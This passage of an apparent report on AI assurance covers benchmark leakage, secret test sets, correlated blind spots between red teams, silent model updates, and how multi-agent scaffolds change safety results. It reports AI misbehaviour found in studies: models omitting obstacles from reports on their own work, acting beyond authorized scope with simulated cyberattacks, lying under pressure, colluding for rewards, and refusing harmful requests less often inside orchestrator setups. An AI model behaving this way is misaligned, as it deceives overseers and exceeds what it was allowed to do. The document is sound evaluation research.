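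Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with the official solutions. In one case it also copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek's model did this for only 9% of the problems. The paper then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
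|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it is harsh because it gives no credit for leaked questions, some of which a model might have solved anyway. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 80.1% of the questions leaked and ERNIE's score falls from 91.2 to 17.2. That means it got about 86% of the questions that didn't count as leaked right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. It may be able to solve such problems without having seen them, or it may have seen the remaining questions too and not written them out. Either way, the original score is poor evidence of how it would handle new problems.

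*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions are less likely to leak than easy ones because specialists write them under controlled conditions and share them less widely. If so, testers could rely more on the hard questions. One exception is ERNIE, which reproduced about 35% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written by specialists, but less than 0.1% of the school science questions in ARC-Easy.

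Leaks also affect tests of agents. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer work, is to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't give vocal ranges, but a hidden script checks for them. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges correctly. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so a few may be wrong. A safety test could leak in the same way. An agent that had learned the refund test's planted notes might resist them but still obey new ones.

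A developer can also tune a system to a test without training it on the actual questions, for example by training it on similar ones. Testers check for this by slightly changing familiar tasks and seeing whether the score drops. On 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

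Those drops of 15.8 and 13.3 percentage points may exaggerate the effect, since the altered tasks could be harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found this problem with HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing sensible endings for short passages. Rewording the questions lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from each suspect model's drop. The corrected effect averaged 18.7 points in models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and was close to zero in models trained only on legitimate practice material.

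They then compared the rankings of 47 public models on the original and reworded questions. The correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Most of the models date from the period of Llama 2 and Llama 3, several generations ago, and leaks seem to have raised their scores by similar amounts. Rankings can change sharply when one model has been exposed to far more of the test than its rivals, as ERNIE's fall from first to last shows. Stable rankings also do little to support an assurance argument, which usually compares a score with a fixed threshold. If leaks add 10 points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same but some unfit models will pass.

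The accounting firm could spoil its own test without any leak from outside. If its staff run the 1,000 jobs, rewrite the prompt to fix the failures and run the same jobs again, the new count partly measures how well they fixed those particular jobs. They could avoid this by tuning the prompt on 500 jobs and saving the other 500 for a single final test.

### What a held-back test set can and cannot protect

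The firm's 500 saved jobs are a held-back test set, material that the people who train or tune the system never see. Outside testers keep such sets too, but using one can expose it, because a developer receives any questions that testers send to its model through its online service. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to look at, keep or train on these questions without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canaries, distinctive pieces of text that let testers check later whether a model has trained on the test set. This check would fail if the developer removed the canary before training.

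A better safeguard is a secure environment in which the developer can't see the questions and the tester can't copy the model. As of January 2026, Anthropic and AISI had tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Scores reveal information even if the questions stay secret. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model, each with a long-run accuracy of 80% on the type of question being tested. The tester scores each version on 100 secret questions. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average, and the developer can release that version and advertise its score. The tester could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or using new questions for the final score.

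Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions or answers. If the secret questions closely resemble public ones, a developer can still raise its score by practicing on the public set.

### When two testers miss the same thing

People can work separately and still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment showed. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Butler and Finelli used the experiment as evidence against relying on several versions of a program.

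Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, even though they had never seen each other's work.

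The experiment involved students and a single program, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to teams that test AI systems. But the same reasoning applies to finding flaws, because a flaw that is hard for one team to notice is often hard for another.

Suppose two teams each miss 20% of the flaws in a system. If their misses are independent, both teams miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 20%, and the second team has added nothing. Between these cases, the share depends on the correlation ρ between their misses:

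share missed by both = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, the share that both teams miss is 12%, three times the 4% for independent teams. The share could be below 4% if the teams deliberately look in different places, and it would be zero if each found everything the other missed.

Comparing the teams' lists of flaws can mislead if the teams share blind spots. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice, multiplying the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. The same method can estimate the total number of flaws from the two lists. Suppose there are 50 flaws and each team finds 40. If the teams' misses are independent, about 32 flaws should be on both lists, and the estimate is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, the correct total. If both teams miss the same ten flaws, all 40 flaws they find are on both lists, and the estimate is 40 × 40 / 40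 = 40. The firm would wrongly conclude that the teams had found everything.

Planting known flaws gives a more direct check, because the firm can count how many of them both teams miss, but somebody has to think of the flaws to plant. Choosing teams with different training and methods also helps. Two outside companies that use the same AI model to generate their attacks may miss more of the same flaws than an accountant and a hacker who share an office.

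A fixed set of attacks also misses some weaknesses, and defenders can tune their safeguards to it. If a developer adjusts its safeguards until they block every attack on a well-known list of 100, the perfect score may show only that it has dealt with those 100. Real attackers can see which attempts fail and change the next one, so the score can greatly overstate resistance to them. Srivastava limits results on misuse to the effort and version tested, and Brundage and colleagues recommend testing safeguards against strong attacks as well as weak ones. A useful claim about resistance would include how long the attackers had, what they knew about the defenses, and whether they could change their methods after a failure.

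### Do insiders find more?

Developers can object that a strict rule about independence could make the search for problems worse. The people who built a system know which parts they rushed and which fixes never quite worked, and they can read its code and training records. An outsider who has three weeks and can only send queries may spend most of that time learning what the builders already know.

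The reply is persuasive when the searchers find a flaw. If one of the invoice agent's programmers shows that a certain kind of credit note makes it copy an old reconciliation, anyone can repeat the test, so it hardly matters who found the flaw. But when the searchers find nothing, readers have to trust that the searchers tried hard and reported everything, and the builders have the most to gain from a clean result. Independence therefore matters most for passes, which are the results an assurance argument usually relies on.

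Deeper access can also give outsiders much of what insiders know. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which can reveal whether it reported only the favorable results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents outside assessments as a complement to internal teams. OpenAI values them partly as protection against "self-confirmation", the risk that a team finds what it expects to find.

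An outside tester who starts by reading the programmers' notes will save time but may adopt their assumptions. The accounting firm could instead have its tester spend the first few days on fresh invoices without the notes, write down every suspicion, and only then meet the people who built the agent.

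## Does a result still hold after the system is updated?

Suppose the accounting firm tests its invoice agent in December and puts it to work in January, with a claim that covers its work until June. In February the developer updates the model. In March an employee rewrites the prompt, and in April the firm turns off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. The agent that did the 1,000 test jobs no longer exists, so the firm needs a reason to think the changed agent would do as well.

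### What counts as a version

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are only one of the things that affect a test result. A useful version record has at least eight entries, plus a note of how the parts connect:

| Part | What the firm would record | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer's name for one fixed release | The developer retrains the model to give shorter answers |
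| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions | Somebody adds "reuse earlier work where possible" |
| Tools | The name and version of each | The ledger software starts returning 50 rows at a time instead of 500 |
| Permissions | Every folder and account the agent can open | The agent gains access to the old reconciliations |
| Retrieved data | The source and date of each document collection | The firm adds a folder of notes from suppliers |
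| Safeguards | The settings of filters and approval steps | A new filter blocks invoices that mention chemicals |
| Inference settings | Reasoning on or off, length limits, randomness, numerical precision | The firm turns reasoning off |
| Build of the test environment | The versions of the test software, server and scoring script | A new script misses copies whose rows are in a different order |

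Some of these entries have large effects even though they look trivial. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports results on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie. Grok 4 Fast answered dishonestly 47% of the time with reasoning on and 63% with it off. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful to the system prompt, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. The same model's dishonesty rate therefore varied threefold depending on the reasoning setting and the system prompt.

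Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that even an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

Developers' reports often leave out details of the test conditions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports on chemical and biological risks and found that a detailed list of test conditions was among the less developed items in all of them.

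### Why a product name does not identify a version

The name "GPT-5" covered several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, with smaller models taking over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI kept training the router on how people used it, so the same question could go to a different model a month later even if none of the models had changed.

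A model can also change while its name stays the same. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6 Luna in September. Developers could use it through OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, under the undated name gpt-6-luna. On 7 October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an update, and the list in its *Deployment safety* includes another for an update on 29 October. Publishing a document for each update is good practice, but a firm that recorded only the name "GPT-6 Luna" can't tell which document describes the model it tested.

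An undated model name can refer to a fixed version or to one that the provider replaces over time, so the firm has to read the provider's documentation to find out which. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic has used undated names for fixed versions since Claude 4.6, alongside aliases that it may redirect to a newer model.

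### Can anyone match a deployed model to its safety tests?

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects the behavior users see and that the provider doesn't disclose. In an audit published in August 2026, they scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on up to 29 questions about versions, change logs and safety tests. They also examined seven companies that host other developers' models. They used only public documents and ordinary API access because that is all most customers have.

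| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as figures | 7 |
| Documents how a customer can fix an exact version | 5 |
| States which exact version each general name points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider match the model in use to a published safety evaluation | 0 |

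Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 only partly ties its results to the released version. Anthropic states that it tested the final released version, but some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest figure is sensible caution in a claim about the worst the model could do, but it doesn't describe the released version.

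OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the company's API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify which dated version produced the results. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers records that OpenAI ran its final rounds of safety tests on the released version, as did Anthropic, Z.ai and, for Grok-4, xAI. It has no such entry for the other four. OpenAI's statement that it tested the released version may well be true, but a customer can't check it.

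How a model is served also differs between hosting companies. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API lacks. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, doesn't.

The audit measures disclosure, so it can't show how often providers change models without telling anyone. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence. The standard for the last row is also high. Naming the tested version isn't enough, because an outsider must be able to verify that the weights, prompt and filters match it. Part of this is clearly feasible, since the host Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents. An evaluator can use the hash to confirm later that the deployed package is identical to the one tested.

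Customers could instead rerun the tests themselves, but six of the nine providers prohibit benchmarking in their terms or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover retesting. A firm that depends on its own retests should get permission for them in its contract.

### Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Developers often test one before training ends so they have time to fix any problems. For example, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for blind spots in its own assessment of Claude 4. Apollo assessed an "early snapshot", according to *notes on claude 4 system card*. Apollo's results can guide the remaining training, but applying them to the released model requires a separate argument.

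The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 lists both a near-final checkpoint and the 5 December release among the versions tested. OpenAI judged that earlier results for the most serious risks still applied because the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, and the base model was the same.

An unchanged base model is some reason to think a result still holds if the result is about what the model is able to do. A little extra training in formatting is unlikely to teach it virology. It is a much weaker reason if the result is about what the model is willing to do. Kaplan trained two small models on correct medical advice, and both then refused fewer harmful requests, even though their base models were the same. The refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points for one and, with reasoning off, by 31 for the other. Kaplan hadn't planned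 these comparisons and calls them exploratory, but they are enough to show that an unchanged base model shouldn't settle the question.

Testing the wrong checkpoint can also make a release look worse than it is. The o1 system card often showed o1 doing worse than o1-preview. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi attributed this to OpenAI not having tested the version of o1 it released.

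xAI gave no reason at all in its report on Grok 4 Fast, which states that every evaluation used a "near-final release checkpoint". This was only a month after its report on Grok-4.

If a developer uses test results from earlier checkpoints to guide training, the final version needs fresh tests, even if the developer has also run the original tests on it. The same was true of the accounting firm's reworked prompt. *nostalgebraist s shortform* describes Anthropic as running the same tests on many snapshots of Claude 4 and using the results to guide training. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, partly to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. An argument that cites a revised system card should therefore give the revision date.

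### How much behavior changes

Newer models aren't reliably safer. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't stay closely enough within its authorized scope. The same article describes an AISI study in which GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's card for the later GPT-6.2 models, which describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But both models were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. That regression could matter more to the accounting firm than the unchanged results.

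Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, looked for regressions between models from a customer's point of view. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each, and checked whether the answers met requirements such as working code or valid formatting. Code for databases and logins was mostly stable from one model to the next. Results varied more on tasks that required structured data. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information that a downstream program might not expect.

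Chishti and colleagues also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one the next, which they took as a hint of a silent change. Chance could easily explain this, since a model that gets a task wrong 20% of the time will still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. They also saw other answers pass in one run and fail in another. Anthropic's own account of three faults in 2025, which they cite, is better evidence of silent changes. One fault misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, with no change to the API.

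A comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023 found that the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A person would have deleted them, but an automated system would have crashed.

Kaplan's more careful experiment used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. Kaplan trained copies of each on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked each copy 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether it would take more access than a task needs, with each question worded in six ways. Another model judged whether each reply was acceptable. Every copy answered everything twice, and the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, which showed how much change to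 expect from chance alone.

The table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
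| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At a 75% harmful share, a test with reasoning on would have shown no problem, although the same weights did 30 points worse with reasoning off. In a later run, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) cut the drop from 21 points to 5. By turning reasoning off in April, the accounting firm could expose a similar change that its December test could not have detected.

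The size of the effect may differ in commercial models. Kaplan induced the changes deliberately, and the training answers contained no reasoning, so the training may have altered mainly how Qwen answers when it doesn't reason. But the experiment is a good reason to test in every reasoning setting the firm might use.

To compare the old and new versions fairly, the firm should give both the same jobs, and run the old version twice to measure how much its results vary between runs. Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure still takes a large sample. Kaplan calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each version. The firm's 1,000 jobs would often miss a doubling of the copying rate.

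### Review, retest or discard

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive for most firms, and ignoring changes would be reckless. Srivastava's R-BED framework proposes a middle course. Each piece of evidence has an entry in a register that gives the exact configuration, the test conditions, an owner, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. The entry also lists the parts of the system on which the evidence depends, and how strongly. When one of those parts changes, a table gives the default response:

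| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support an existing authorization up to a stated deadline, but may not be used for new decisions until someone reruns the test. If the evidence is invalid, the claim goes back to "unresolved".

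The invoice agent's 1,000-job test depends critically on the model and the prompt. A separate check that the agent can't open the old reconciliations depends critically on permissions, not on the model. If the February update is a major change, it invalidates the job test but not the permission check. If the March prompt edit is a patch, it requires a review. The firm has to repeat one test instead of two, and in a case with hundreds of pieces of evidence it could avoid a lot of retesting.

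These responses, which Srivastava presents as illustrative defaults, rely on each entry listing all its dependencies. If an entry lists none, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest. But if it lists some and omits one, it will wrongly show "no effect" when the omitted component changes. This could easily happen with reasoning settings, because Srivastava's ten example components include neither inference settings nor the test environment.

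The firm also has to judge how large a change is, which it can't do if the provider doesn't describe the change. Abraham and Bucknall propose measuring the change in behavior instead. Under their scheme, a large shift in abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a smaller drift across a fixed set of test prompts would require new documentation. Any change to parts such as prompts, filters or tools would require disclosure, whatever its measured effect. They suggest changing the test prompts regularly or keeping some private.

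Chishti and colleagues propose that customers block an update until it passes their own tests, with a separate threshold for each kind of risk. Kaplan's results support separate thresholds. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven traits didn't change, although the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. But customers can block an update only if the provider lets them keep using the old version.

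### When small changes add up

R-BED's table covers one change at a time. Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't model how patches accumulate, and advises organizations to set a limit on cumulative change.

Suppose the invoice agent starts with a copying rate of 0.2%, and each of 12 monthly patches adds 0.1 percentage points. After a year the rate is 1.4%, above the firm's 1% limit. Reviewers check evidence that depends critically on the patched part 12 times, but each review covers only one small, apparently harmless change. They don't review evidence that depends on the patched part less strongly.

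Testing each patch only against the previous version wouldn't help much. The firm would need about 39,000 jobs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, from 0.2% to 0.3%, but roughly 900 to detect the whole rise from 0.2% to 1.4%. It should compare each new version with the one it originally tested, as well as with the last. To do this, either the provider must keep the old version available or the firm must have saved its results, the jobs and the test software.

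An expiry date gives some protection against changes that nobody notices. Under Srivastava's rules, permission to use a system can't outlast the expiry date of any evidence it depends on. If the firm sets the job test to expire in June, it has to run a new test by then even if its change log is empty.

### How regulators handle change

American medical device law lets a manufacturer get approval for some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and release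 the update only if it still catches a stated share of strokes. Retraining the software to find tumors would need a new application because that is a new use.

The EU's AI Act also allows for planned changes. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess whether each system complies with the law before it goes on the market. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

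The FDA reviews the plan for updates, including the tests an update must pass, whereas many providers under the EU's AI Act carry out their own assessments. The FDA's approach demands more at the start but leaves less to dispute later. Under the AI Act, a provider that changes a prompt or a filter may have to decide for itself whether the change affects compliance significantly.

Abraham and Bucknall criticize terms such as "substantial modification" because regulators rarely tie them to a measurable change in behavior. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include an indicative threshold, but it is based on the amount of computing used for a modification. It applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to prompts, filters and routing. The amount of computing is also a poor proxy for the effect on behavior, since Kaplan changed Llama's results by 31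 points with only 6,000 training examples.

Some sectors have even less guidance. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in banking, but Srivastava notes that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI.

Neither the FDA's rules nor the AI Act's high-risk rules would normally cover an agent that reconciles invoices, but the accounting firm could still write a change plan before January. The plan might allow a model update after 473 fresh jobs with no more than one copied reconciliation, and prompt edits after a review. It could also state that turning off reasoning or giving the agent access to another folder creates a new configuration that needs its own argument.

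## How much do results change with the arrangement of agents, tools and networks?

Suppose that in May the accounting firm splits its invoice agent into three agents, all running on the same model as before. An orchestrator agent divides up the job and sends instructions to one agent that searches the ledger and another that fills in the reconciliation. The old agent could see where each figure came from, but the agent that fills in the reconciliation may receive only a list of figures and an instruction to enter them, so it can't tell that they come from last month's reconciliation.

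Several research teams have kept the model fixed and changed the arrangement of agents, tools and networks around it. Some changes tripled the rate of harm in their tests, and many made no detectable difference.

### One agent or a team

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 arrangements of agents in three environments: a web browser, a desktop computer and a coding workspace. The arrangements differ in how the agents divide the work, who passes messages to whom, and how much of the others' work each agent can see. In every harmful test, a malicious user asks for something the system should refuse. The researchers record whether the system refuses at the planning stage, refuses later, takes some harmful steps or completes the task.

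In the browser, GPT-4o completed 10 of 100 harmful tasks working alone. It completed 31 when arranged as an orchestrator with four specialist agents, one each for opening pages, filling in forms, scrolling and clicking. This arrangement also did slightly better on harmless tasks (98% against 93%), so a buyer who checked only usefulness would have picked the riskier system.

The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each model completed. "One executor" means an orchestrator that hands its whole plan to a single agent.

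| Model | Alone | One executor | Two specialists | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 21 | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 5 | 38 | 31 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 29 | 42 | 35 |

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increases to fragmentation, in which each specialist sees a harmless-looking piece of the task and no agent judges the whole. Fragmentation can explain only part of the increase for GPT-4o, because its orchestrator received the entire request. GPT-4o refused 75% of tasks at the planning stage as a single agent, 94% with one executor, and 45% with four specialists. Something about having specialists to direct seems to have made the orchestrator less likely to refuse.

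GPT-4o's fall from 10% to 5% with one executor is weaker evidence than the rise to 31%. Even if all five tasks behind the difference changed in the same direction, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. Two other designs with a single executor gave 5% and 3%, which hints at a real improvement. But the same change raised Qwen3-VL's rate from 9% to 21%, so a firm couldn't rely on it as a general safety measure.

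Of the 44 harmful desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed five alone, seven with one executor and three with four specialists. With so few tasks, differences of two could easily be chance. GPT-4o completed only two alone, though it refused slightly less often than GPT-5.4. It was poor at operating a desktop, completing 2% of the harmless tasks compared with GPT-5.4's 42%. An assurance argument based on GPT-4o's low completion rate on harmful tasks would rely partly on its incompetence, and could fail as soon as the firm installed a better model.

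### Star, chain and mesh

An orchestrator with specialists around it is a star. In a chain, the agents work in a fixed order and each receives the previous one's output. In a mesh, any agent can hand work to any other, with no coordinator. Hagag and colleagues tried all three with four GPT-4o specialists and got these percentages of harmful tasks completed:

| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
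|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star is the worst arrangement in the browser but the best of the three teams in the other two environments. The explanations for these differences are plausible, but they came after the results. Agents in the mesh can see the user's full goal, so each has a chance to recognize it as harmful. In the coding chain, agents design, write, review and test in turn, as in ordinary engineering, so a request for malware may look like a normal specification to the later agents. The mesh differs from the star both in its connections and in what its agents know about the goal, and the experiment can't show which made the difference.

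The ranking of arrangements also depends on the model. In the browser, the star was clearly worst for Qwen3-VL (37%, compared with 21% for the chain and 20% for the mesh), but for Llama 70B the mesh was as bad as the star. GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every arrangement.

Giving GPT-4o agents shared memory, so that each could read the others' full history, did not reliably improve safety. It helped consistently in one of six combinations of topology and environment, made safety worse in two and had no clear effect in three. With a star topology in the browser environment, for example, the rate went from 31% to 33%.

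*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later set of experiments, gives similar results, but it isn't an independent replication because it shares most of its authors and some of its tests with the earlier work. Moving Qwen3-235B from working alone to a star arrangement of agents raised its rate of successful misuse in the browser from 17% to 36% (95% interval for the increase, 7 to 31 percentage points). The choice of model mattered more. Working alone without added defenses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never completed a harmful task, while Llama 70B did so 27% of the time.

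*ORBIT* also includes a test in which agents assigned software tasks to developers while some of the agents secretly colluded to get a larger share of the rewards. The colluding agents gained no measurable advantage with any model or topology tested. The test may have given them little to gain, so the result doesn't show that agents would behave honestly where collusion would benefit them.

### How a scaffold can lose part of the question

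The experiments above all involve a user who wants to do harm. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, looked instead at standard safety benchmarks, and registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data. Six models answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers:

- ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, may call a tool, reads the result and continues.
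- A critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the draft answer and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers.

On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points was too small to matter, and the 90% intervals for the ReAct and critic differences both lie within that margin. Intervals this narrow rule out a large average effect, whereas a small study that found no effect could have missed one.

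The average of the critic's results conceals effects that cancel out. The table gives the change from direct use in percentage points, where a plus sign means a better score:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

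Of these 12 differences, only four meet the 2-point standard. Three of the four are for ReAct, which therefore comes closest to having no effect. But Gringras's version of ReAct had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question itself, and about three-quarters of its runs called no tool. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent with a browser and access to a company's accounts.

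The map-reduce result has a mechanical explanation, at least in part. Most of the questions are multiple choice. Suppose one question describes two job applicants, an older man and a younger woman, and asks which is bad with computers. The correct option is "not enough information". The model might turn this into the smaller question "Which applicant is likely to struggle with computers?" and send it to a separate call, or worker. The worker isn't given the option "not enough information", so it may name the older man. The final call receives the original question and all the options, but it also receives the worker's answer.

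To see how often this happened, Gringras recorded the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Markers for answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third.

Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and repeated 200 questions with five models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored, a recovery of 91% of the loss. The same change recovered 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

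The drop of 7.3 points is therefore real for anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold. A company whose customers type ordinary questions might see no such decline, because those questions have no answer options to lose. In a separate comparison, Gringras found that removing the options from otherwise identical safety questions raised scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, though an unknown part of that gap comes from a difference in scoring method.

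A scaffold's name is a poor description of it. On the same 50 bias questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a map-reduce chain built with the toolkit LangChain. In the LangChain version, every worker saw the original question.

The wording of instructions can affect results as much as the way calls are connected. In another experiment, every scaffold made the same four calls and only the wording changed. With minimal instructions, accuracy on the bias questions changed by less than 4 points in all six models. When the instructions told the models to look aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in all six, by 2 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. Most of the drop came from questions where the passage did identify the person, because the models more often answered that nobody could tell. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions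 raised scores on TruthfulQA. A version record that listed "four calls in sequence" but left out the reviewer's prompt would not show what caused these differences.

### What 0.5% of the variance means

Gringras also calculated that scaffold type explains 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The scaffold figure is small mostly because of arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that scaffolds hardly matter.

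Every answer counts as either safe (1) or unsafe (0). With an average safe rate of about 73.65% for the four setups, the variance of individual answers is 0.7365 × 0.2635, or about 0.194. The setups' own rates differ from that average by 2.25, 1.45, 1.35 and 5.05 points, so:

variance between setups = (2.25² + 1.45² + 1.35² + 5.05²) / 4 ≈ 8.6 squared points, or 0.00086

share of variance = 0.00086 / 0.194 ≈ 0.4%

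The 0.5% comes from Gringras's fuller calculation, which allows for the model and the benchmark. One scaffold that makes an extra 7 answers in 100 unsafe is enough to alarm a regulator, but that effect is very small compared with the ordinary variation between answers.

Averaging across models hides much of the remaining variation in scaffold effects, because increases and decreases cancel out. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. These changes differ by 35.6 points, but the average for all five models tested on this benchmark rose by only 0.4 points. The largest gap for a single model on a single benchmark was 47.5 points, between DeepSeek's best and worst scaffolds on TruthfulQA.

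The 15.1% for benchmarks largely reflects some tests being harder than others, so it is no more informative about danger. Models answer about 91% of the bias questions safely and 34% of the sycophancy questions.

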